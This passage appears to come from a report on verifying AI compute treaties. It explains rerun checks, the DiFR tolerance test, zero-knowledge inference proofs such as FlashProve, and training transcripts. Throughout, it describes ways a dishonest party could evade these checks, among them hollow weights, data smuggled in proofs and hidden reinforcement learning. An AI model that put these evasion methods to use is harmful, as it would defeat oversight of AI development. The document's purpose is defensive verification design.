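- the model's weights, in the same number format
- the way the model was divided among the chips
- the versions of all the software
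- the number of requests in the batch

Only the batch size changes from moment to moment, so State A would have to log just one extra number for each forward pass. In his tests, the results depended on how many other requests were in the batch, not on their contents. State B could then check one customer's request without reading the others. This may not work for every model, because in some designs, parts of the network called experts can handle only a limited number of tokens at once, so one customer's request can affect which experts process another's.

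Cankaya found one source of true randomness. Some routines for models in compressed integer formats let many parallel calculations add to a shared total in whatever order they finish, and this order changes from run to run. When he switched the same model to a different routine, the results became repeatable. An agreement could require State A to avoid routines that add in a varying order.

He also reproduced the chips' rounding in software on an ordinary processor. His program correctly predicted every bit for four types of Nvidia chip. Most tests covered separate parts of Qwen 3 4B, a small model with 4 billion weights, but he also reproduced a complete forward pass through its 36 layers. In *Hawkeye*, Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026) likewise reproduced Nvidia chips' matrix multiplications exactly on an ordinary processor.

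State B could therefore rerun the work on domestically made processors, without relying on the chips it is trying to check. The program is slow, and nobody has yet worked out how much faster it could be. But even if rerunning the work this way were a thousand times less efficient than using the original chips, 3,000 checks a day would take only about as much computing power as 35 of those chips provide.

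An exact match would also reveal much about how State A produced an answer, because different software or a different batch size usually leaves different rounding errors. Cankaya argues that these errors can serve as a fingerprint of the whole setup. However, batch size no longer affected the reading of prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens, and some neighbouring batch sizes, such as four and five, occasionally gave identical results when producing tokens. In those cases, State A could add an undeclared request without changing the declared answer. State B would have to detect it another way, for example by comparing the declared work with what the chips had time to do.

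Cankaya tested inference, not training, and used public software. A leading developer's own programs may contain more routines with random ordering. State A would have to reveal enough about them in the audit room for someone to repeat their arithmetic.

### Accepting small differences

If State B can't reproduce the conditions exactly, it can check whether the differences are small enough to be rounding errors. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) developed a method for this in *DiFR* (short for "divergence from reference").

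A model gives every possible next token a score. To vary its answers, the software adds a random number to each score and picks the token with the highest total. The random numbers come from a seed, so anyone with the same seed can generate them again. State B reruns the model with that seed and calculates

*margin = highest total − total of the token State A recorded*

Suppose the rerun gives "dog" a total of 5.4, "cat" 5.3 and "fish" 2.0. If State A recorded "dog", the margin is zero. If it recorded "cat", the margin is 0.1, which rounding could explain. If it recorded "fish", the margin is 3.4, which suggests that another model or other settings produced the token. A single token rarely proves anything, so State B averages the margins over many tokens.

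Karvonen and colleagues tested three open-weight models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, using about a million tokens for each of nine setups. More than 98 per cent of tokens matched exactly when both sides used the same settings. Those that differed usually had only two or three plausible alternatives.

The team then tested how quickly the method could detect changes to the setup. They first stored the model's weights in a less precise 4-bit format, which a dishonest company might do to save money. The method distinguished this from honest work almost perfectly within 300 tokens. A subtler change, which stored only the model's intermediate results in a less precise format, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect.

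The researchers also tried to deceive the check. They adjusted how randomly the altered model chose its tokens so that the tokens' average likelihood under the declared model looked normal. A simpler test that measures this likelihood without using the seed then did little better than guessing. DiFR still detected the change, because the shared seed leaves much less freedom in the choice of tokens.

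Using honest work from several types of hardware made almost no difference for two of the models, but it weakened the results for the third, Qwen3-30B-A3B. That model's normal variation was wide enough to hide the smallest changes, such as a slight increase in randomness. The method worked well again when both sides used the same type of chip and the same software.

A second version compares the model's internal values instead of its tokens. State A compresses these values into a short fingerprint while the model is running, and State B compares it with a fingerprint from the rerun. This detected the 4-bit format with two tokens. But State A could write any text, run it through the declared model and save the resulting fingerprints. These would match even though the model didn't generate the text, so State B still needs the check on tokens.

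Another tolerance-based method, from *Nondeterminism-Aware Optimistic Verification for Floating-Point Neural Networks* (2025), sets a permitted error for each type of operation in a model and accepts results within these limits.

A DiFR rerun in the audit room can be three to five times faster than the original work because State B feeds in the whole recorded answer at once and checks every token in parallel. But this gives the expected answer to the machine doing the rerun, so a sabotaged machine could give those tokens high scores. The controller could reveal each token only after the machine had reported its own choice, but this would lose most of the speed advantage. State B could probably accept the slower method because so few records need checking.

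A tolerance also affects the sampling calculation. Karvonen and colleagues measured their results at a false-alarm rate of up to 1 per cent. If State B checked 3,000 honest records separately at that rate, it could get 30 false alarms. It could raise the threshold, but would then miss more real cheating. Averaging over many records reduces false alarms and can still reveal a change to State A's whole system, but a few false records would barely affect the average. DiFR is therefore better at detecting a wrong model used throughout a service than at finding one false answer among a thousand honest ones. State B could still use it as a quick first test, then do an exact rerun of anything suspicious.

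### Whose machines should do the rerun?

State B learns most if it controls the machines, which can read the program and the weights and confirm exactly what calculation produced the answer. They must still determine whether that calculation was inference or training. No procedure can do this for every possible program, and State A could deliberately make its code confusing. The parties could avoid the problem by approving a list of programs and models in advance. During an audit, the machines would then only have to check that the hashes of the code and weights match those of an approved program and model.

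But State B's machines then handle State A's weights, code and customer data, so even a tiny leak from the audit room could matter.

Alternatively, State A could rerun the work on its own machines and give State B only hashes of the inputs and outputs, which State B would compare with those from the taps. This removes the risk of a leak through the machine doing the rerun, but State B also loses most of what it could learn. It can't read the code, so a match shows only that some program, possibly a training program, turns this input into this output.

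State B can still observe from outside how much data went in, how much came out, and how much computing the rerun could have used. It can limit the computing without trusting State A's chips by capping their number and setting a deadline. The results must match exactly, because State B can't look inside the calculation to judge whether a difference has an innocent cause.

### Ruling out training without reading the code

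Reuter and colleagues (2026) argue in *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* that these outside measurements can be enough to rule out frontier training. They call work compartmentalized if it divides into small pieces that someone can repeat separately, each within set limits on input, output and computation. They argue that inference naturally divides this way and that frontier training can't, even with an algorithm designed to pass the test.

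State A would first commit to a fixed copy of its model and inference program by sharing a hash of both. State B wouldn't see either, but the hash would show that neither had changed. State B would then pick random pieces of recorded work, and State A would have to reproduce each output using only the fixed copy, the recorded input and the permitted amount of computing.

Inference passes easily because a request with a million tokens takes up only about 2 megabytes, and repeating the answer takes limited computing. Suppose State A has trained a new model on a trillion tokens and wants to pass off the finished weights as the output of one piece of work. Reproducing them from the fixed copy would take a million times as much text, about 2 terabytes, and at least a million times as much computing. Many recent models were trained on 30 to 100 times more text than this, which would widen the gap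 further.

State A could instead divide the training into small steps, each with no more text than an ordinary request. But every step starts from the weights that the previous one produced, and these are no longer in the fixed copy. State A would have to supply them as part of the input, along with the other values that the training program carries from step to step. For a trillion-weight model, at the 8 bytes per weight used earlier, this comes to 8 terabytes:

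| Piece of work | Input needed for a rerun | Compared with a large request |
|---|---|---|
| Answering a request of a million tokens | 2 megabytes | 1 |
| Training on a trillion tokens, as one piece | 2 terabytes | 1 million times larger |
| One small step in training a trillion-weight model | 8 terabytes | 4 million times larger |

Even if State A compressed this data 146-fold, as Covenant-72B did with its updates, each step would still need about 27,000 times as much input as the request. State B therefore doesn't need very precise limits. It could allow ten times more input than today's text services use, and the limit would still be far below what each step would need.

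The argument has not yet had the independent scrutiny a treaty would require. Its central claim covers every training algorithm, including ones nobody has invented yet, so testing today's algorithms can't settle it. The gap is also smaller for small models and for retraining that changes only a few weights. Services that accept images or video would need higher limits than text services.

State A would also need to update its fixed copy from time to time, if only to improve its products. If it could update the copy whenever it liked, it could train a little, commit to the new weights and repeat. The parties would have to limit how often State A makes updates and agree where new weights may come from. State B would also have to make sure that the machines doing the rerun held no extra data beforehand, which might require wiping their memory.

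Reruns don't catch hidden reinforcement learning, in which declared chips generate attempts at a task and hidden chips train on them. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests that a developer might use 95 per cent of its compute for the attempts and 5 per cent for secret training. Every attempt would pass the audit, because the recorded work is exactly what State A says it is. The check can still limit how quickly the newly trained weights return to the declared chips. Without regular updates, the model that generates the attempts falls behind the one in training, but it isn't clear how much this would slow State A down.

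### Telling a fault from a violation

Sooner or later an honest audit will fail. A stray particle may flip a bit in a chip's memory, a disk may lose a file, or the audit software may contain a mistake. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* distinguishes three kinds of failure:

| What happens | What it means |
|---|---|
| State A can't produce data that matches the hash | State A has failed the challenge |
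| The data matches the hash, but the rerun gives a different result | State A described the work or its conditions falsely, or there was a technical fault |
| The three groups of computers disagree | No result leaves the room, and the parties investigate the disagreement |

The strict rule for missing data makes sense because State A could otherwise deliberately lose any record that might incriminate it. It can protect itself against accidental losses by keeping several copies.

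A mismatch between the rerun and the record is harder to interpret. If a chip made an error during the rerun, running the work again on another machine should produce a match. But if a chip made an error during the original work, the record itself is wrong, and every correct rerun will disagree with it. State B can't tell from that one record whether the chip failed or State A cheated.

The frequency of such errors can help State B distinguish them from cheating. Suppose tests before the agreement show that hardware faults spoil one record in 100,000. A daily audit of 3,000 records would then find a spoiled record about once a month, but two or more on the same day only about once in six years. Two mismatches in one audit would therefore be a strong reason to look further. State B could take extra samples from the same chips, model and hours. Random faults should be scattered, or traceable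 to a defective part, whereas a secret project would probably leave a cluster of false records.

Tolerating faults gives State A some room to cheat. If the parties excuse one mismatch in each audit of 3,000 records, the limit on the share of false records rises from 0.1 to about 0.16 per cent. They can restore the original limit by checking about 4,750 instead.

Excuses do more damage to deterrence. In the earlier example, State A would gain 40 by cheating and lose 100 if caught. If it expects its excuses to work half the time, State B has to raise the chance of detection from 40 to 80 per cent, which takes about 1,600 checks instead of 510. If State A expects them to work more than 60 per cent of the time, no number of checks will deter it. But if State B treats every fault as a violation, false accusations will soon cause the agreement to collapse.

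The parties therefore need to agree in advance on what happens after a mismatch. Cankaya proposes first testing the system to learn which false alarms are typical. When a mismatch occurs, State A would then reveal more in stages until both sides can decide whether the cause was error or malice. The stages might begin with a second rerun, continue with maintenance logs and more records from the same machines, and end with inspectors examining the chips. Each stage would expose more of State A's secrets, so State B might raise false alarms to learn them. Nobody has yet written a procedure that both sides could accept, and Cankaya leaves the details open because they are partly political.

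## Could cryptographic proofs replace trusted equipment?

Rerunning the work on State B's machines exposes State A's secrets, but if the rerun happens on State A's machines, State B can't tell which program ran. A zero-knowledge proof could avoid both problems. The proof is a file that State A would compute from the recorded work, and State B could check it on an ordinary processor that it made itself. A valid proof shows that a model with a particular fingerprint produced a particular output, without revealing anything else about the weights.

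### Turning a model's arithmetic into equations

*Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026) sets out what such a proof claims. The public part consists of the model's architecture (its layout, such as the number and width of its layers), the input, the output, and a commitment to the weights. The weights themselves are private. The proof shows that the declared architecture, running with the committed weights on this input, gives exactly this output. State A would produce it roughly as follows:

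1. It commits to the weights once. Every later proof refers to this commitment, so State A can't switch models between requests.
2. It runs the recorded input through the model and keeps every intermediate value.
3. It writes each operation as an equation. If two weights are 3 and 2 and their inputs are 4 and 5, the equation is 3 × 4 + 2 × 5 = 22. Rounding and other operations that aren't simple sums or products need equations of their own.
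4. It commits to the intermediate values, and a random number then determines a single test of all the equations.
5. It reveals the few values that the test requires, masked with random numbers so that they carry no information about the weights.

The fourth step is what keeps the proof short. Suppose there are *n* equations, and *e* is the difference between the two sides of each one. In an honest record every *e* is zero. The test combines them all using a random number *r*:

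*e<sub>1</sub> + e<sub>2</sub>r + e<sub>3</sub>r<sup>2</sup> + … + e<sub>n</sub>r<sup>n−1</sup> = 0*

If even one equation is wrong, at most *n* − 1 values of *r* can make the total zero. With a trillion equations and 3 × 10<sup>38</sup> possible values of *r*, a false record passes with probability of about 3 × 10<sup>−27</sup>. Real systems spread the test over several rounds but rely on the same principle.

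State A must not know *r* before it has committed to its values, or it could choose errors that cancel out. It therefore has to calculate *r* by hashing its commitments, so that changing any value also changes the test. Hashing also lets State A build the proof without exchanging messages with the other state.

Cryptographers call a short, quickly checked proof of this kind a zkSNARK. Some older versions depend on mathematical problems that a quantum computer could solve, which would let its owner forge proofs. FlashProve, a prototype Anthropic released in November 2026, uses hash functions instead. Anthropic expects these to withstand quantum computers (Razzaq, 2026, *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*).

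### What State B would still see

State B normally needs to know the model's architecture to check the proof, because the architecture determines the equations being checked. The proof can therefore keep a trillion weights secret without hiding the design, which might fit on a few pages. A limit on outgoing data has the same weakness, because a design that short could be sent out without exceeding the limit.

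FlashProve hides slightly more than the weights, though the model's architecture stays visible. In some layers of its test model, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, a router sends each token to one of 128 experts, and another expert processes every token. The Chinese technology reporter 孙 (2026) explains in *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包* that the proof shows each token was routed correctly without revealing which of the 128 experts received it.

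Cryptographic proofs can also hide the program. State A could prove that a general-purpose virtual computer ran a committed program, or wrap one proof inside another that shows only that the program was on an approved list. Both methods require more computation. Developers of proofs for large language models have mostly concentrated on hiding the weights.

Keeping the prompt and the answer private is a bigger problem for a treaty. A customer who checks a proof already has both, but State B shouldn't see either. The proof would have to hide them and show only that they match the hashes from the network taps, which means turning the hash calculation into equations as well. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) lists hash functions among the operations its system can prove, and the system is designed to support DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. FlashProve's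 checker needs the prompt and the answer in readable form, so for now State B's checking computer would have to stay inside the audit room, though it would no longer need the weights.

### From 15 minutes to 9 seconds

Developers first applied these proofs to smaller tasks. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) used them to show that a model with secret weights had achieved its stated test results, so users didn't have to trust the developer's claim.

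Proofs for large language models took much longer to compute. zkLLM (2024) needed roughly 803 GPU-seconds (seconds of work by one AI chip) for one proof with a 13-billion-parameter model. dcolley (2026), in the survey *Verifiable AI Inference*, puts this at about 15 minutes. In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* still described the best zero-knowledge methods as thousands of times slower than ordinary inference and infeasible for large models.

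FlashProve changed this estimate considerably. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents it as a way for customers to confirm which model answered them, and as one possible tool for verifying limits on the pace of AI development. Researchers from Anthropic, the Swiss university EPFL, MIT and the cryptography company StarkWare contributed to it. They tested it on the 400-billion-parameter model Maverick, using one Nvidia H100 and an ordinary 24-core processor.

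Committing to the weights took about 39 minutes. State A would have to do this only once for about 16 million requests (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*). Each test request had a window of 1,024 tokens. A single proof took about 58 seconds, but 24 proofs computed together took 223 seconds, or about 9 seconds each. Each proof was about 19 megabytes.

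Three design choices account for much of the speed. Only about 17 billion of Maverick's parameters are active for each token, and FlashProve does work only for those. It proves requests in batches after the model answers, so it can process all the tokens of a request at once. It also keeps the weights in the server's main memory and feeds them to the chip in pieces, so one chip with 80 gigabytes of memory is enough.

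An earlier open-source system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove the same model's processing of 1,000 tokens. 孙 cautions that the two results aren't directly comparable, because VerInf ran on a DGX Spark, a small desktop machine, and proved a somewhat different task. But VerInf's proof was 93.6 gigabytes, about 5,000 times the size of FlashProve's, and a faster chip alone wouldn't have made it smaller.

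### Seventy to 95 times what?

Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that a proof takes 70 to 95 times as much chip time as running the model normally. If State A had to prove every request, a data centre with 200,000 chips would need another 14 to 19 million for the proofs, compared with the 20.2 million that Epoch AI counted worldwide.

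The multiple depends on what the proofs are compared with, though. The researchers measured ordinary serving with vLLM, a widely used program for running models, on eight H100s. Proofs took about 72 times as much time per chip as vLLM did in batches of 24, and about 94 times as much as it did at the heaviest load they tested. These figures cover only prefill, the stage in which a model reads a prompt. Writing an answer token by token usually takes more chip time per token, so the multiple could be lower for services that produce long answers.

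FlashProve's speed also depends on which tokens count as proven. Its headline figure of 110 tokens per second includes every token in the request's window, but the main test checked only the one output token that followed the prompt. When the researchers checked every token of the reply, the time did not measurably increase. The speed was 39 tokens per second if only those reply tokens count.

The two programs didn't run quite the same model either. vLLM used 8-bit floating-point numbers, while FlashProve used a public 4-bit version of the weights, converted so that all arithmetic used whole numbers. The figure of 70 to 95 is therefore a reasonable guide to this prototype's overhead, but it doesn't measure the overhead of adding proofs to an existing service.

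### A budget of 100 chips

As with reruns, State A would have to prove only the records that State B picks at random. At zkLLM's speed, 100 chips could produce

*100 × 86,400 seconds ÷ 803 seconds ≈ 10,800 proofs a day*

If a day passed without a failure, the sampling formula for reruns would give 95 per cent confidence that no more than about 0.03 per cent of the records were false, which is the work of 56 chips in a fleet of 200,000. The 100 chips that compute the proofs are 0.05 per cent of the fleet, so even the slow system of 2024 might have been practical. The table repeats the calculation for FlashProve's batches of 24, using its short test requests.

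| Proof system | Proofs a day | Largest false share after a clean day | Equivalent in a fleet of 200,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM on 100 chips | 10,800 | 0.03% | 56 chips |
| FlashProve on 1 chip | 9,300 | 0.03% | 65 chips |
| FlashProve on 100 chips | 930,000 | 0.0003% | Less than one chip |

State B's share of the work is even smaller. Checking a FlashProve proof takes 17 seconds with 24 processor threads (tasks that a processor runs in parallel) or 21 seconds with one, so three threads could check 10,800 proofs a day.

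Those proofs would add up to about 200 gigabytes a day. Each one contains random numbers, and State A might be able to replace some of those numbers with hidden data to smuggle out the results of secret work. State B could prevent this by checking the proofs inside the building and letting out only the verdicts.

Customers who rely on proofs would have to wait for them and might act on a tampered answer before the check failed. The delay matters less for a treaty, since State B would audit old records anyway.

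### Long conversations

The budget assumes short requests, and FlashProve's limit of 1,024 tokens is far below what current services handle. To prove the last word of a long conversation, State A normally has to prove how the model processed everything before it. At 110 tokens per second, one chip would take about 15 minutes to prove a 100,000-token conversation. State A would need 32 chips to prove 3,000 such conversations a day, or about 320 chips if each conversation had a million tokens.

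Those are minimum figures, because models compare each token with all the earlier ones, and that work grows with the square of the length. Even if the proofs needed ten times as much computation, 3,000 a day for conversations of 100,000 tokens would take only 0.16 per cent of the fleet. But nobody has published a reproducible proof for a conversation this long with a frontier-sized model. The company Attestable has reported 53 tokens per second on one H100 for a 31-billion-parameter model and a 16,000-token sequence. noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* notes that, as of 12 August, outsiders could not repeat the test and the company hadn't disclosed which proof system it used.

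State A could reduce the work by committing to the model's cache of intermediate results. Each new token would then be a separate record, with the existing cache as part of its input. State B could ask for a proof of a single token, and State A wouldn't have to prove the whole conversation again.

However, this makes each false record more useful to State A. Suppose the fleet produces 400 million tokens a second and 0.03 per cent of the steps are false, or about 10 billion a day. If State A can falsify only the tokens, at four bytes each, it can hide about 40 gigabytes a day. If it can also falsify the cache entries, at 30 kilobytes each, it can hide about 300 terabytes a day. The caches usually stay inside a small group of chips, so State A couldn't simply send this data out of the building, but it could use the space to carry secret work from one step to the next. Limiting the number of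 false records through sampling therefore does little to limit how much data they contain.

Checking only part of a calculation also saves work. *NanoZK* (2026) produces a separate proof for each layer of a model, so State B could check a random selection of layers. If it checked six layers out of 60, it would have a 10 per cent chance of including any particular false one, and would need about ten times as many records for the same confidence as a full check. The Argentine Center for Cryptography and Distributed Systems has developed CommitLLM, which does not use zero-knowledge proofs. The provider commits to its work and answers random challenges later, while its chips run normally. But CommitLLM is designed for open-weight models, which have no secret weights to protect.

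### Proving the model that customers use

A proof also has to use the same arithmetic as the service it covers. If State A serves a model in floating-point numbers but proves a whole-number version, the two will sometimes choose different tokens, and State A won't be able to prove those answers even though it gave them honestly. Karvonen and colleagues found that close to 98 per cent of tokens matched in inexact reruns. If 98 per cent matched here too, a 100-token answer would match in full only 13 per cent of the time, assuming that the mismatches are independent.

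State A could serve the whole-number version to everyone, but any slowdown would then affect the entire fleet, as with software that makes reruns exact. Even a 5 per cent slowdown would lose a hundred times as much computing capacity as setting aside 100 chips for proofs.

State A could instead write equations for the exact rounding of its AI chips. The rounding rules are known for several types of chip because Cankaya, and Badash and colleagues, have reproduced them in software. But equations for a long sum with rounding at many points require more computation than equations for adding whole numbers. Allowing a small difference would require less computation, but State A could then hide messages in its choice of tokens, as it could with an inexact rerun.

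FlashProve's main test confirmed that the output was the model's highest-scoring token, which is simpler than verifying a token chosen partly at random. For services that choose tokens randomly in this way, a proof would also have to cover the random numbers, and State A would have to commit to their seed in advance so that it couldn't pick one that suited it.

### When the equations are wrong

The tiny probability of passing a false record holds only if the equations describe the model correctly. Suppose the model has to divide a number by 10 and round down. The matching equation is

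*input = 10 × output + remainder*

For an input of 47, the output is 4 and the remainder is 7, since 47 = 10 × 4 + 7. The remainder also has to be between 0 and 9. If a programmer forgets this condition, 47 = 10 × 3 + 17 passes too, and State A can "prove" that the output is 3.

Programmers have made errors of this kind in proof systems before. Such errors are easy to miss because every honest proof still passes. More sampling doesn't help, because if State A knows of a gap that State B has overlooked, it can pass three million checks as easily as 3,000. State B's main protection is that it can demand new proofs of old records once someone finds the error.

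Anthropic used its model Claude to help build FlashProve. The team wanted stronger assurance than a human review of Claude's code, so it wrote the main security guarantees in Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. FlashProve includes a slow reference verifier in Lean and a fast verifier in C++. The two agreed on every test proof.

Pogorelec describes the gaps that remain. The team doesn't guarantee that the technical paper, the protocol in Lean and the running code all match. Someone has to read the Lean statements and confirm that they express what the designers intended. The program that produces the proofs has had no formal checking. A fault there shouldn't let a false record past a sound verifier, so it is less of a danger to State B. But if the program masked its values badly, State A could reveal information about its weights.

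Such claims can easily be wrong, as the company Succinct found in its own work. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes checking 30 pages of mathematics in Lean and discovering that one protocol could reveal a very small amount of information, where the company had promised it would reveal none. The corrected secrecy guarantee also applied only if the verifier followed the rules. An error like this may be harmless in practice, but two rival states would want to find it before they relied on the system.

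### What a valid proof leaves open

A proof could replace the three groups of computers that rerun State A's work, along with the powerful chips they need. State B would still need the network taps to show that the request and answer belong to real traffic, because State A could invent a request, run it through an approved model and produce a valid proof.

A proof also doesn't show what other chips were doing. Anthropic suggests that companies could submit proofs of their inference over a given period to help regulators enforce limits on training. 孙 notes that these proofs would confirm that the inference took place but couldn't rule out that the company was also training another model. State B would still have to count the chips and compare their capacity with the declared work.

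That comparison could also mislead State B. *Hollow-LLM Attack* describes committed weights that make a model's computation trivial. If most of the weights are zeros, for example, State A can skip the corresponding multiplications and still get the correct output. The proof would be valid, but the chips would have been busy for much less time than expected for a model of that size, and State A could use the remaining time for hidden training. State B could guard against this by accepting only commitments to models that the parties have already tested.

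The best early use of these proofs is probably to confirm that the model in use is the one that passed the tests. Participants at the *AViD Workshop 2026* considered this technically feasible with current methods and commercially useful, since developers also want to know whether an intruder has tampered with their models. But Anthropic calls FlashProve "intermediate progress", and Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic працює над системою для підтвердження ідентичності моделей штучного інтелекту* that neither Anthropic nor any other laboratory plans to deploy it. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) extends zero-knowledge proofs to training, where State A would have to prove how it produced the weights as well as how it used them.

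## Can permitted training be verified, or only its absence?

An agreement might allow some training, such as small runs or work on safety. State B then can't treat every sign of training as a violation, and the network caps and memory wipes that hinder forbidden runs would also hinder permitted ones. Kimpson's signature check, which uses power sensors, stopped flagging training once the recordings of permitted work included some training. State B therefore has to examine the training itself to decide whether it followed the rules.

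Verifying permitted training is harder than checking a model's answers to customers. Taps can record only samples of the traffic between pods. An answer depends on a fixed model and a prompt, while step 50,000 of a training run depends on the 49,999 steps before it. Researchers also keep changing their code and settings, sometimes mid-run, so a short list of approved programs would soon be out of date. Some rules concern things the computation doesn't reveal, such as where the data came from.

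### Training transcripts

Most proposals start with a transcript, which records the code, the data in the order the model saw it, and snapshots of the weights during training. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) describes an early version. The developer arranges hashes of the data and settings in a tree, where each hash covers the ones below it, and signs the hash at the top. To reveal one item out of a million, the developer supplies only that item and about 20 hashes. A checker with the complete record could repeat the training and confirm the final weights, but this would take as much compute as the original run.

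Proof-of-learning, which Hengrui Jia and colleagues introduced in 2021, lets a checker repeat only parts of the run. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) explains that the developer saves snapshots of the model during training, along with a list of the data used and other values needed to resume training, including optimizer state such as running averages of past gradients. The checker loads one snapshot, repeats the training steps that follow, and rejects the record if the result is too far from the next snapshot.

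The weak point of proof-of-learning is that the checker has to allow for rounding differences. A dishonest developer can try to construct snapshots of the model that stay within that allowance without having trained it as described. By 2023, researchers had published attacks on proof-of-learning.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) added two defences. The developer commits to a random seed in advance, so it can't search for a convenient one later. The checker also relies on the tendency of models to do unusually well, for a short time, on examples they have just seen. If State A says that a batch of text came just before the tenth snapshot, the model's loss on that text should dip at the tenth snapshot and then partly rise again. In the paper's experiments, these methods caught a wide variety of attacks, including all known attacks on proof-of-learning.

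The dip shows that State A used the declared data, but it doesn't rule out other data. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) added undeclared text to a run and found that the 2023 method couldn't reliably detect it. That is a serious gap for a treaty, because State B worries more about extra training than about missing training.

### How much of a run to repeat

*SciCheck* (2026), a system for checking scientific results, returns to rerunning training as a check. It divides a run into segments of a fixed number of steps. The developer commits to the starting state, the data and the final weights of each segment before a random draw selects which segments to check. *OVIG* (2026) divides runs similarly and includes the optimizer state in every snapshot that needs it.

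The length of the segments matters a great deal. Suppose a run has a million steps, each snapshot takes up 8 terabytes, and 1 per cent of the segments are false. State B wants a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one of them:

| Steps in a segment | Number of segments | Storage for all snapshots | Share of the run that State B repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 8 petabytes | 26% |
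| 100 | 10,000 | 80 petabytes | 3% |
| 10 | 100,000 | 800 petabytes | 0.3% |

Short segments save compute but take a lot of storage. *SciCheck* avoids most of that storage by sampling segments after each pass through the data, so the developer can delete the snapshots that weren't selected. State B could then no longer recheck old segments with better software.

One false segment in a training run can do far more harm than one false answer in an inference log. State A could train a model in a hidden hall and insert its weights at a single point in the recorded run, leaving every other segment genuine. If State B reran 300 out of 100,000 segments at random, it would have a 0.3 per cent chance of picking the false one. State B would do better to compare every pair of consecutive snapshots and always rerun the segments in which the weights changed most. State A would then have to spread the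 change over many segments, and random checks would be more likely to find one of them.

After every step, Liu and Sharma's program records a fingerprint of the weights that is much smaller than a snapshot. To make the fingerprint, the program multiplies the weights by a fixed set of random numbers and hashes the result. A change to only a few weights would almost certainly alter the fingerprint, while a larger change is easier to catch when steps are rerun. In tests, the program reran 1 per cent of steps and detected when the trainer had added, removed or replaced data at the rates that earlier research associates with effective tampering. Training a model with 2 billion weights took at most 19 per cent longer and used at most 11 per cent more memory.

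Liu and Sharma also tried to alter a model with 100 million weights while keeping its fingerprint the same, and the check detected every attempt they report. But the design was meant to make research papers trustworthy. Its fast version relies on a disguised program on the trainer's own machine, which they assume the trainer can't forge or modify. A state could put far more effort into breaking such a program than a researcher could, so a treaty would need the taps and the audit room instead.

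### Counting compute across crashes, copies and sites

A limit on training compute also needs a rule for what to count. For each token, every weight takes part in about two operations on the way forwards through the model (a multiplication and an addition) and about four on the way back. This gives a common estimate:

*operations = 6 × weights × tokens*

Training a model with 100 billion weights on a trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, which is below the draft treaty's limit of 10<sup>24</sup>. The chips may perform more operations than this. Some training programs save memory by discarding intermediate values and running the forward calculation again, which raises the total to about 8 × 10<sup>23</sup>. A run that crashes also has to repeat the steps since its last snapshot.

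Training steps lost in a crash don't contribute to the final weights, so State A might want to leave them out of the count. But it could then try ten settings for the same stretch of training, keep the best result, and describe the other nine attempts as crashes. Counting everything the chips did would prevent this, though honest developers with unreliable hardware would use up their allowance faster.

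Splitting a run creates the opposite problem. Suppose State A trains a model with 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, sends copies to three sites, trains each copy with another 2 × 10<sup>23</sup>, and averages the results. No copy has used more than 8 × 10<sup>23</sup>, but the combined model contains the work of

*6 × 10<sup>23</sup> + 3 × (2 × 10<sup>23</sup>) = 1.2 × 10<sup>24</sup>*

This is over the limit. Adding up the three copies' totals would give 2.4 × 10<sup>24</sup>, because it counts the original training three times. State B can get the right figure only if each run's record includes the hash of the weights it started from, so that State B can count each earlier run once. If State A claims to have started from scratch, State B can use the committed seed to regenerate the initial weights and confirm that they contain no earlier training.

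The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists the amount of compute, and its division between training and inference, among what inspectors could check now or soon. That seems right for the total capacity of declared chips. Attributing compute to particular models is harder, and the parties would also have to decide whether to count the compute used to generate any AI-written text that a model is trained on.

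### A design for proving a frontier run

Rerunning segments brings State A's weights, data and code into the audit room. Zero-knowledge proofs could avoid this, but training is much harder to prove than inference. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, training takes far longer, often involves randomness, and carries information from each step to the next. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes systems that prove each step and fold the proofs into one certificate for the whole run.

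Other systems prove only that a committed model reaches a claimed score on inputs the auditor chooses. The work of proving this doesn't depend on how long the training took. *zkLLMPoT* works this way, even though its name stands for a proof of training. State B would learn from such a proof how well the model performs, but not how much compute or which data went into it.

The most ambitious design comes from Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, which they published in June 2026. It covers the whole process of pre-training, the first and usually longest stage of learning from text:

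1. Before the run, State A commits to its dataset, its initial weights and a private description of one training step. It can also commit to a cap on operations.
2. State B picks random examples from the dataset, and State A proves one complete step on them. This ties the description to what the chips really do.
3. During the run, the chips hash six intermediate results in every layer at every step. Taps hash the messages between machines.
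4. State B picks a step, one part of the calculation, and random entries in it. State A repeats the step on its own chips and proves that those entries follow from the committed values.
5. The proofs link the layers and steps together, since the output of one layer has to match the input of the next. Software combines them into a file of about 200 kilobytes.

Each step's proof also adds to a running count of operations. If the total went over the cap, State A couldn't produce a valid proof. State B sees only a hash of the model's design, though it can work out the number of layers.

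Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that this would add 2 to 10 per cent to the cost of training a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, or $2–10 million for a $100 million run. Baker and colleagues had put the overhead of zero-knowledge training proofs at about 500,000 times. The difference comes mainly from checking samples instead of proving every operation. By checking 4,605 random entries, State B would almost certainly notice an error that affected 1 per cent of a result, but would have less than a 0.5 per cent chance of noticing one that affected a millionth of it.

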